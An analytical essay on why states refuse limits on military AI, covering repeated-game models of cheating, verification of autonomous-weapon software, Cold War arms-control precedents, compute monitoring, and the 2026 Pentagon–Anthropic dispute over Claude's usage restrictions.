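Limits can therefore last if next year matters at least half as much as this year. That doesn't seem very demanding, but a belief in decisive victory makes the condition harder to meet. A government that expects the first state with advanced AI to win for good sees little point in protecting cooperation in later years, so its *w* is close to zero. It also places a higher value on building alone. If that value rises from 5 to 9, the threshold for *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

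The threshold also rises, to about 0.71, if a state can cheat for two years before its rival notices. Even a high *w* makes lasting limits possible but does not guarantee them. If each state expects the other to build every year, neither gains by stopping first.

### How long would a lead last?

Autonomy appears to have more military value than most weapons that states have given up. Sauer (2021), who favours regulation, points out in *Stepping back from the brink* that armies could easily do without blinding lasers, a niche weapon, and that other weapons could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions. Autonomy could improve almost any weapon, so states would give up more by limiting it.

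A large advantage in one battle may not decide a war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. But on land, drones seem to have made the front lines more static, because neither side can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them.

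Rivals can also copy or steal software quickly. In the same interview, for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that American AI companies' lead of six to 12 months means nothing if the US military is five or ten years behind in adopting what they make. An army that learns to use AI better could keep its lead for longer, because new ways of organising an army spread more slowly than software.

Fast copying can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose one state builds while its rival limits, but the rival notices and catches up halfway through the year. The first state gets 5 while it is ahead and 1 once both are building, an average of 3, which is no better than mutual limits. If the rival catches up after a quarter of the year, the first state averages 2 and the rival 0.75. Limiting is then the better choice if the rival is more than 20 per cent likely to limit too. When officials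 warn both that AI spreads fast and that being first is decisive, their claims partly undermine each other.

### Do rivals react to each other?

The argument against limits depends on the claim that American restraint won't slow rivals, because they will build weapons regardless of what the United States does. If that is true, American weapons won't provoke them either, but the argument's supporters seldom mention this.

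A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make others less secure, so that they arm in turn. Jervis's example is the British navy, which Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open but which could threaten any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade, whatever Britain intended. Fear of what a rival might be developing can also lead a state to arm. Germany's interest in poison gas before it used the weapon in the First World War came partly from fear of French work on gas.

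Recent military spending shows the major powers reacting to each other less than talk of a race suggests. The figures and explanations below come from SIPRI (2026).

| Country | Spending in 2025 | Change after inflation | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | Much less military aid to other countries |
| China | $336 billion | +7.4% | Plan to modernise its forces by 2035 |
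| Russia | $190 billion | +5.9% | War in Ukraine |

China has increased its military spending for 31 years in a row, but it spent 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2025, the same as its average since 2016. That looks more like steady modernisation than a response to each American decision, although the modernisation itself may be a long-term response to American power. China's neighbours react more visibly. Japan's military build-up follows from its concerns about China and North Korea, and Taiwan raised military spending by 14 per cent in 2025, its largest increase since at least 1988.

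States also learn from wars they are not fighting in. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars probably speed up military AI competition by showing what works. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the US military for being slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields. If the war in Ukraine persuades both Washington and Beijing to build drones, a promise of restraint by either would remove only part of the other's reason to build them.

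### An arms race or a security dilemma?

Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI is a security dilemma but not an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which at least two rivals increase military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent. Scharre cited an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In 2025 he put AI's share at about 1 per cent and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition".

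The 2025 figures support him. Chinese and Russian spending grew faster than Wallace's normal range but by less than 10 per cent, while American spending fell.

The Pentagon's request for 2027 looks much more like a race. The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than in 2026, including $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the drone and counter-drone request is triple the 2026 level. Funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, which Breaking Defense (2026) calculated as an increase of 24,070 per cent. Part of that increase comes from bringing all the Pentagon's drone programmes together, an official told Task & Purpose.

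Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the money. Only $1 billion of the group's $54.6 billion was in the base budget. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the full request also depended on $350 billion from reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. By June, senators were doubtful about another reconciliation bill, according to Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about a twelfth of the request, though the two categories may not match exactly. It includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, which would still be 13 times the group's 2026 budget. The bill had not become law by November 2026.

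Military budgets may also be a poor way to detect a race in cheap software. If Ukraine put a $100 guidance module on each of the 9 million drones it planned to buy in 2026, the modules would cost $900 million, about 1 per cent of what SIPRI estimates Ukraine spent on its military in 2025. An army could therefore give AI guidance to its whole drone fleet without coming near Wallace's threshold. Other measures also have problems. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that there are so many statistics on AI strength that a careful selection can support any story.

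Scharre thinks the competition can be dangerous even without an arms race. He worries that militaries will skip tests to deploy AI first, as the United States did with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

He also worries about speed. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals switched to "Terminators" that made faster decisions, even bad ones. Each side might automate more to keep up, until neither could control the fighting. Stock exchanges faced a similar problem with automated trading, and regulators required trading to halt automatically when prices moved too fast. No regulator can impose a halt on two armies, so the states would have to agree on one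 themselves.

### The cost of holding back alone

The more vulnerable a state is, the worse it is to limit alone. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the stag hunt above, if the result of limiting alone falls from 0 to −3, limiting is worthwhile only when the rival is more than two thirds likely to limit, instead of one third. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does.

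Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, American officials disagreed about how much danger from the Soviet Union their country could withstand. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be almost certain.

How much a state risks by accepting limits on military AI also depends on what it gives up. Talks on autonomous weapons have centred on banning those that nobody can use lawfully and regulating the rest. Kmentt doubts that weapons beyond human control offer any military advantage. If they don't, a state would lose little by giving them up, even if its rivals kept them. Work's worry about speed is a reason to think they might. But a state that kept automated missile defences and gave up only weapons that hunt people would take a much smaller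 risk than one that gave up all autonomous weapons.

The argument also tends to leave out the outcome in which both sides accept limits. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither would build. The third premise has the same gap, because it compares limiting alone with a race, while a treaty would limit both sides.

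### Why Cold War rivals accepted limits

Despite their bitter rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, banned a class of missiles and reduced their long-range nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, connect this to the end of American nuclear superiority. The United States tried to lock in its lead in the 1940s and 1950s, but by the early 1960s the lead had mostly gone and neither side could expect to win a nuclear war. Both still sought an advantage, which made deterrence less stable, and they eventually negotiated limits.

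By then, states had less to gain from building weapons while a rival held back. They also had less to fear from cheating, because a state with hundreds of warheads that would survive an attack loses little if its rival hides ten more.

Péczeli (2024) adds another reason in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*: great powers have often used arms control to preserve their own advantages. Both reasons rest on self-interest, so distrust alone can't explain why states refuse limits now.

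However, the Cold War offers little support for early regulation. If Fujimoto and Benz are right, the rivals accepted limits only after building huge arsenals and losing hope of a useful lead. Governments that still hope to win with AI may be where the United States was in the 1950s. Fujimoto and Benz also note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change during long negotiations.

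New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This supports the view that limits between great powers may not survive a collapse in relations. It is weaker evidence on whether they could agree on limits for AI, because Russia had made further talks on nuclear cuts conditional on limits to American missile defences, a dispute that isn't about AI.

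The treaty also had only two members, whereas a useful limit on military AI would need China as well. Suppose three states play a stag hunt in which accepting limits is worthwhile for each only if there is more than a one-third chance that both others will accept them. If each of the others is independently 50 per cent likely to accept, the chance that both will is only 25 per cent, which is too low. Each would have to be more than about 58 per cent likely to accept. A third major power therefore makes cooperation harder even if it is as trustworthy as the other two.

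### Weaker states and deterrence

Weaker states can seem to gain most from limits, because they can't afford to compete with the major powers and are more likely to face their weapons. A major power might refuse a treaty for that reason, believing it would restrain strong states for the benefit of weaker ones. Kmentt argues that waiting for everyone to agree leaves the decision to the most heavily armed states.

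The best reply to the case for refusing limits is that cheap autonomous weapons threaten powerful states too. Scharre thinks their low cost gives smaller groups a relative advantage, and the threat to Russian ships in the Black Sea is a good example. Sauer argues that great powers have their own interest in limits, because the technology will spread and make crises more dangerous. He also reports that India sees autonomy as a chance to catch up with more advanced militaries, so a ban would hurt some weaker states. Ukraine would probably lose a great deal from one while it is under attack. Limits on cheap autonomous drones would tend to protect states that already have expensive fleets, while limits on large coordinated swarms would do more for states that can't build them.

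The best argument for building is that it can prevent a war. The Senate Appropriations Committee wants record annual funding partly to "deter our adversaries". Scharre says deterrence matters most in the case of Taiwan, because a Chinese invasion becomes more likely if Xi Jinping believes China could succeed and keep the United States out. He also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming is sometimes rational even when rivals arm in response. Making a potential attacker less secure can be good if it stops the attack.

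But a weapon deters only if the other side knows about it and believes it will work. Rivals can count ships and aircraft, but Scharre points out that they can't easily tell whose swarming software is better without fighting. Secret improvements in software may therefore leave both sides confident of winning, which makes war more likely. Visible stocks of drones should deter better, and a state can have those while keeping people in control of targeting.

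Deterrence and limits are also compatible. Péczeli proposes restricting the most destabilising uses of new technology while letting competition continue. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, similarly says in an interview republished by 80,000 Hours that the United States and China should "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent conflict. Competition is a good reason for a state not to give up useful weapons on its own. To rule out a narrow agreement that binds both sides, supporters of this argument would also have to show that a rival could break the agreement and gain a dangerous lead before anyone noticed.

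## Why limits on military AI are hard to verify

A state could break a limit on autonomous weapons without changing anything an outsider can see, because a few lines of code may separate an AI-enabled weapon that a treaty allows from one it bans. Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement comply, has mostly relied on physical evidence. Inspectors count missiles and measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

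### One drone, two programs

Suppose a company sells an attack drone with two versions of its software. Both search an area, recognise vehicles and steer the drone into a target. Version A sends the operator a picture and waits for a command before attacking, while version B attacks without a command. Only version B makes the drone an autonomous weapon, but the airframe, camera, computer and warhead are identical. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon.

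An inspector can't tell which version of the software the drone runs by weighing and X-raying it. Inspectors faced a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors used a radiation detector to tell them apart, since the two missiles carried different warheads and gave off different patterns of neutrons. A detector can't do the same for the drone, because software leaves no such physical trace.

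Reading a drone's code would help an inspector, but it would also show a rival how the drone recognises targets, and so how to build better decoys. The inspector would also need proof that the drone was running the code they had been shown. Even then, the owner could load a different version the next day. In a hypothetical case, 500 technicians who each took ten minutes per drone could convert 100,000 drones in about 33 hours. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from a Washington think tank, concludes that inspections will remain a weak solution unless states can deal with such fast updates, perhaps by monitoring software continuously or building the limits into hardware.

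In 2021 the US commission on AI and national security called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for ways to verify it. Altmann (2024), a retired physicist who wants a ban, disagrees with the commission's conclusion in *Verification Is Possible*. But he accepts that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

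### What slow detection does to an agreement

In the previous section's repeated game, a state gets 3 a year for keeping an agreement. A cheat gets 5 a year until its rival notices and 1 a year after that, and *w* is the weight of next year's result relative to this year's. If cheating stays hidden for *k* years, keeping the agreement is at least as good when:

3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5(1 − *w*^*k*) / (1 − *w*) + *w*^*k* / (1 − *w*)

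Multiplying by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*^*k*, and therefore:

*w*^*k* ≥ 0.5

In other words, the first year of punishment must matter at least half as much as this year does.

| Years of hidden cheating (*k*) | Lowest *w* at which limits can last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Real monitoring is more likely to have some chance *q* of catching a cheat each year than to catch every cheat after a fixed delay. A state that cheats for a year gains 2 now, but with probability *q* it loses 2 in every later year. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when *w* ≥ 1 / (1 + *q*). If *q* is 0.25, *w* must be at least 0.8, about the same as with a three-year delay.

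Monitoring can therefore work even when it is far from perfect. For a government with a *w* of 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of getting caught each year is enough to make cheating unattractive. But if the weapon gives a larger advantage, so that cheating is worth 9 a year instead of 5, the chance has to be one in three.

### Seeing enough without showing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections are often the reason states refuse limits. Inspectors who can tell whether a base holds banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the refusals, because a state could remove its rivals' fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

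In their model, a deal is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Suppose a rival needs access to 60 of a state's 100 bases to be confident that the state isn't cheating, but the state can safely open only 40 (invented figures). The two sides will make no deal, even though both would be better off with one.

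Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. American suspicion had some basis, because Iraq intended to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

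Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to monitor Germany. The great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of those races, but not how much of the arming this trade-off caused. Their model also assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. The second assumption is doubtful for drones, because a drone with a quick operator or a pre-programmed route can look autonomous. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, and any false alarm ended the agreement, it would have only about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years, even if every state obeyed it.

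### Four technologies on two scales

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses of 24 weapons technologies, and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use each one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widespread.

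The table applies their scheme to four cases. Their own categories are slightly broader, such as chemical technology instead of precursors.

| Technology | Military and civilian uses | Spread through army and economy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Hard to distinguish, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Narrow | Intrusive inspections |
| Chemical precursors | Hard to distinguish | Narrow in armies, wide in industry | Inspections with limits that protect trade secrets |
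| Biological laboratories | Hard to distinguish, partly because the agents are microscopic | Wide | A ban without verification |
| AI software | Hard to distinguish, because the difference is in the code | Becoming wide in both | No treaty on military AI |

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, made up of technologies that are widespread and have similar military and civilian uses. They place cyber weapons, modern drones and, since 1953, biotechnology in this zone, and they expect military AI to join them. But AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied, so this is a prediction from their theory rather than a finding.

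The scheme also does not easily explain why chemical weapons have an inspection system and biological weapons do not. Vaynman and Volpe write that both kinds of weapon belong to specialised military units, while the related civilian industries reach into much of the economy. By that description, limits on the two should be similarly hard to verify. Quantity may explain more of the difference, since an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent but can grow a large amount of bacteria from a tiny sample.

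A technology can also move out of the dead zone or into it. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. It wanted extensive inspections, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

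Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. AI software would become easier to control if military versions came to look or behave differently from civilian ones, but nothing so far suggests that they will.

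### Chemical inspections and biological trust

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections by the OPCW. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of the biological treaty's members that it still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

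Chemical inspectors have confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, so inspections can work for a dual-use technology when the weapons are bulky and their owner has declared them. Inspections have worked less well on hidden weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after it joined. CNAS attributes Syria's use of gas to its not fearing retribution, a problem that better detection alone would not solve.

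The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and Russia admitted it only in 1992. Western governments had suspected the programme since an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect. If a state expects to hide its cheating for 17 years, the weight it puts on the future in the repeated game must be at least 0.96 for it to comply.

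Inspectors may not find a hidden weapons programme. Iraq hid most of its biological programme from UN inspectors for years after the Gulf War, until the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed it.

Members of the biological weapons treaty spent years negotiating a system of checks, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that it would catch few cheats and put defence and business secrets at risk. These objections are the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The American rejection ended the talks, so Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) generalise too far in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* when they write that the major powers that blocked those checks are the same ones now resisting rules on autonomous weapons.

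Comparing the chemical and biological weapons treaties does not isolate the effect of inspections, because biological weapons are also easier to hide. AI software is more like biological weapons than chemical ones in this respect, since anyone who has it can copy it, delete it and restore it later.

### Checking attacks instead of weapons

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should regulate the use of a technology when they can't verify who has it. A treaty could allow remotely controlled drones but require a human to control each attack. Nobody would have to prove what a stored drone could do. But other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

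Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check such a rule in 2013. Their proposal, which ICRAC (2018), a group of experts who favour robot arms control, has circulated as a working paper, relies on sealed records:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the names of those responsible. The drone records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
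3. An international body collects the codes, while the army keeps the records.
4. Months later, when the records no longer help an enemy, the body asks for some of them and computes the codes again.

The delay addresses much of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because outsiders see secrets only once they can no longer affect the fighting. The method can also handle very large numbers of attacks. If 1 per cent of an army's recorded attacks broke the rule, and checkers could recognise violations, a random sample of 300 attacks would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation.

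But a matching code shows only that nobody has changed the record since the army made it, not that the record was true or that the army recorded every attack. Altmann adds a safeguard for drones that return. The control station sends its code over the radio link, and the drone stores it as proof that the link existed. Most small attack drones explode on their targets and can't bring that proof back, so the control station has to compute and store both codes. If jamming cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, the records can show which target a human chose, but not whether the drone switched to another.

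Logs would be more useful for decision-support systems. They could show that an officer spent 20 seconds on each target or never rejected one, but not whether the officer's information was right. For example, a log could show proper human approval at every step of the American missile strike that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation that identified old data as a likely cause, because the Maven targeting platform still listed the school as a military site.

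CNAS found that complete bans on a weapon have usually lasted better than rules that allow it in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and on bombing cities, for example, collapsed in wartime. A rule requiring a human to control every attack would be simpler than those limits, but armies would have a strong reason to break it because jamming can cut operators off from their weapons.

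### Wreckage, reaction times and visible hardware

Outsiders can collect some evidence that a weapon acted autonomously without the attacker's cooperation. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for hundreds of drones adapting together to events. A large group of drones is weak evidence on its own, because drones can fly pre-programmed routes.

Downed drones provide better evidence. A drone that could not receive commands probably operated autonomously, and investigators used this reasoning after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Kallenborn also considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. This is less convincing now that some Russian drones choose targets using the kind of small computer hobbyists buy. Encryption or a self-destruct device can stop investigators from establishing how a drone operated, and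 they cannot use wreckage to assess weapons that a state has stored but not used.

States could also ban something visible instead of the software. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software chose the targets. CNAS compares this to Cold War treaties that banned whole classes of missile because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Inspectors could recognise a banned drone at a base or a parade, but not one that a workshop assembled from civilian parts the night before an attack. Armies would also have to give up the small armed drones they control remotely. Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles but thinks it is too late, because too many countries already have armed drones.

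### Checks on large computing sites

The most detailed technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips over several months:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
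- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Several imperfect checks are more likely to catch a violation than one. If each of three independent checks has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation in a year, together they have a 66 per cent chance. In the repeated game, that lowers the weight a state must place on the future from 0.77 to 0.60. But the checks may not be independent. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence defeats both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. Baker and colleagues also expect states to be able to get around the three hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

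Finding a large data centre is easier than knowing what it does. National intelligence agencies can look for unusual power use, chip imports and payments, but have more trouble detecting violations in software, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Inspectors could visit the sites today, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would also find no physical difference between permitted and banned computations, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a computing cluster. That could expose a false account of a declared site but would not reveal a hidden site.

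These checks suit limits on training the most advanced general models, including those that might help people make biological or cyber weapons. They would do little about autonomous drones, whose recognition software can run on a $100 computer. They also can't control what an army does with a model it has already downloaded.

### Incident channels and unverified promises

An incident channel is an agreed way for governments to contact each other when something goes wrong, for example when a drone crosses a border and attacks. It is useful for false alarms. If one state can quickly explain an apparent violation and offer flight records, the other has less reason to retaliate or abandon an agreement. The channel detects nothing by itself, and a government that attacked deliberately can use it to lie.

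States can also make promises that nobody can check. Péczeli's example is a pledge not to launch cyber operations against another state's nuclear command systems. She suggests enforcing it by threatening to respond in kind, but carrying out that threat would create the danger the pledge was meant to prevent. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on military AI that includes keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Péczeli thinks such norms are difficult or impossible to verify but may gradually make some conduct unacceptable. CNAS notes that rivals probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command.

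States have often accepted arms control rules without verification. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Their count doesn't measure how well states obeyed the agreements. But CNAS argues that armies in war are restrained mostly by the fear that the enemy will respond in kind, whether or not a treaty provides for inspections. The enemy can only respond to a violation it notices, so this fear would protect a rule against autonomous attacks on cities better than a rule about what software a drone carries.

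The difficulty of verification is therefore a strong objection to banning the possession of autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to limiting how armies use them. Altmann says that governments have sometimes used this difficulty as a pretext for opposing arms control. A government that sincerely saw verification as the main obstacle would have good reason to help test sealed attack records, which need no new technology and could be tried by its own forces in an exercise.

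## The fear of stifling innovation and the case for acting early

A state might refuse limits on military AI even if it could verify that its rivals were obeying them, because it fears losing something useful. Governments usually describe this as a concern about innovation. The concern is strongest with early regulation, since nobody yet knows everything a new technology will be good for.

### Collingridge's dilemma

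David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change or restrict a new technology cheaply, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily habits depend on it, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

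People don't know how useful a new weapon will be. According to CNAS, that makes an early ban easier in one way, because no army relies on the weapon yet and no military office has an interest in defending it. But states hesitate to give up a weapon that might prove decisive, and they may underestimate how horrible it will be. People foresaw the harm of bombing cities, but they fully understood the harm of poison gas and nuclear weapons only after armies had used them.

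Autonomous weapons are past the earliest stage, but drones that choose their own targets are still rare enough that a limit on them would count as early.

### Three claims about innovation

People who say limits would stifle innovation may mean that limits would burden civilian AI, rule out weapons that might spare civilians, or slow a country's own forces against a rival. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

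In November 2024 Russia explained its vote against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons by saying that it opposed "artificial prohibitions" on such weapons and on the "technologies used to create them", Creutz reports. Those technologies include cameras, small computers and recognition software, most of which have civilian uses. But the members of the CCW had already agreed in 2019, in a set of guiding principles, that their measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. Russia's concern about civilian technology is therefore a good reason to draft a treaty carefully, but a weaker one to refuse any treaty.

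Whether civilian AI would suffer depends on what the treaty restricts. A parcel company could still fly drones if the treaty banned weapons that attack without a human decision, but not if it banned the navigation software that both use. Lawmakers can separate military from civilian uses. The European Union has done so, although its AI Act regulates civilian AI and, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, exempts AI that serves only defence or national security.

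The risk to civilian industry grows if states want to control who possesses a capability. When League of Nations delegates discussed how to limit air forces in 1926 and 1927, they argued over whether to regulate civil aviation too, because a country could convert its airliners for war (Ford, 2021, *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*). A limit on how armies carry out attacks would avoid most of this problem.

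The United States has argued that emerging technologies can spare civilians. In 2018 it submitted a paper to the CCW talks on their "humanitarian benefits," which Creutz cites for the argument that machines can follow the laws of war better than people. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which Ford quotes, suggests that a mechanism to deactivate an autonomous weapon after a certain time could be useful.

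The claim is plausible for some weapons, such as Ukraine's Octopus interceptors, which destroy attack drones on their way to cities. A ban broad enough to cover them could lead to civilian deaths. But better aim, warnings about nearby civilians and automatic deactivation don't require a weapon to choose its own human targets, so a ban limited to weapons that do would still allow all three. Governments that make this argument also need to show that they intend to use autonomy to protect civilians. Hegseth's slogan, "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality", which Hiebert quotes, suggests that he has other priorities.

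Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, a memo of 9 January 2026, is mainly about moving faster than rivals. According to Hiebert, it calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the military's use of AI. Its plans for AI agents range from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A subsection on responsible AI promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". It requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on the dispute that followed.

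Limits can slow an army, but a treaty that bound both sides would slow its rival too. The barriers in Hegseth's memo are also mostly American procedures, which he could remove without refusing a treaty. The argument for speed also conflicts with the humanitarian argument, because testing whether an autonomous weapon spares civilians takes time.

Chang (2025) argues in *Taming the Terminator* that states can reduce the risks "without stifling innovation" by banning only the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, and agreeing on non-binding technical standards for the rest. This is convincing for nuclear weapons, where a faster decision is itself a danger, but less convincing for small drones, because armies want them to be autonomous so that they can keep attacking when they lose radio contact.

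### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause contributed to an unusual dispute in which a government rejected a supplier's limits on the use of its product. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company removed most of them but kept these two prohibitions.

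On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that his concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company, and the formal designation followed on 3 March.

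Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon replied that the government, not a company, should decide how the military uses AI within the law. It also argued that a supplier it didn't trust might disable or alter a model during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If so, his objection was reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly defends the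 Pentagon, arguing that an essential supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

The fear of sabotage had less support. In her August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred all suppliers from disabling or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that troops depend on. That rule addresses sabotage more directly than the designation did, and it doesn't single out one company.

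Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the designation before it |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

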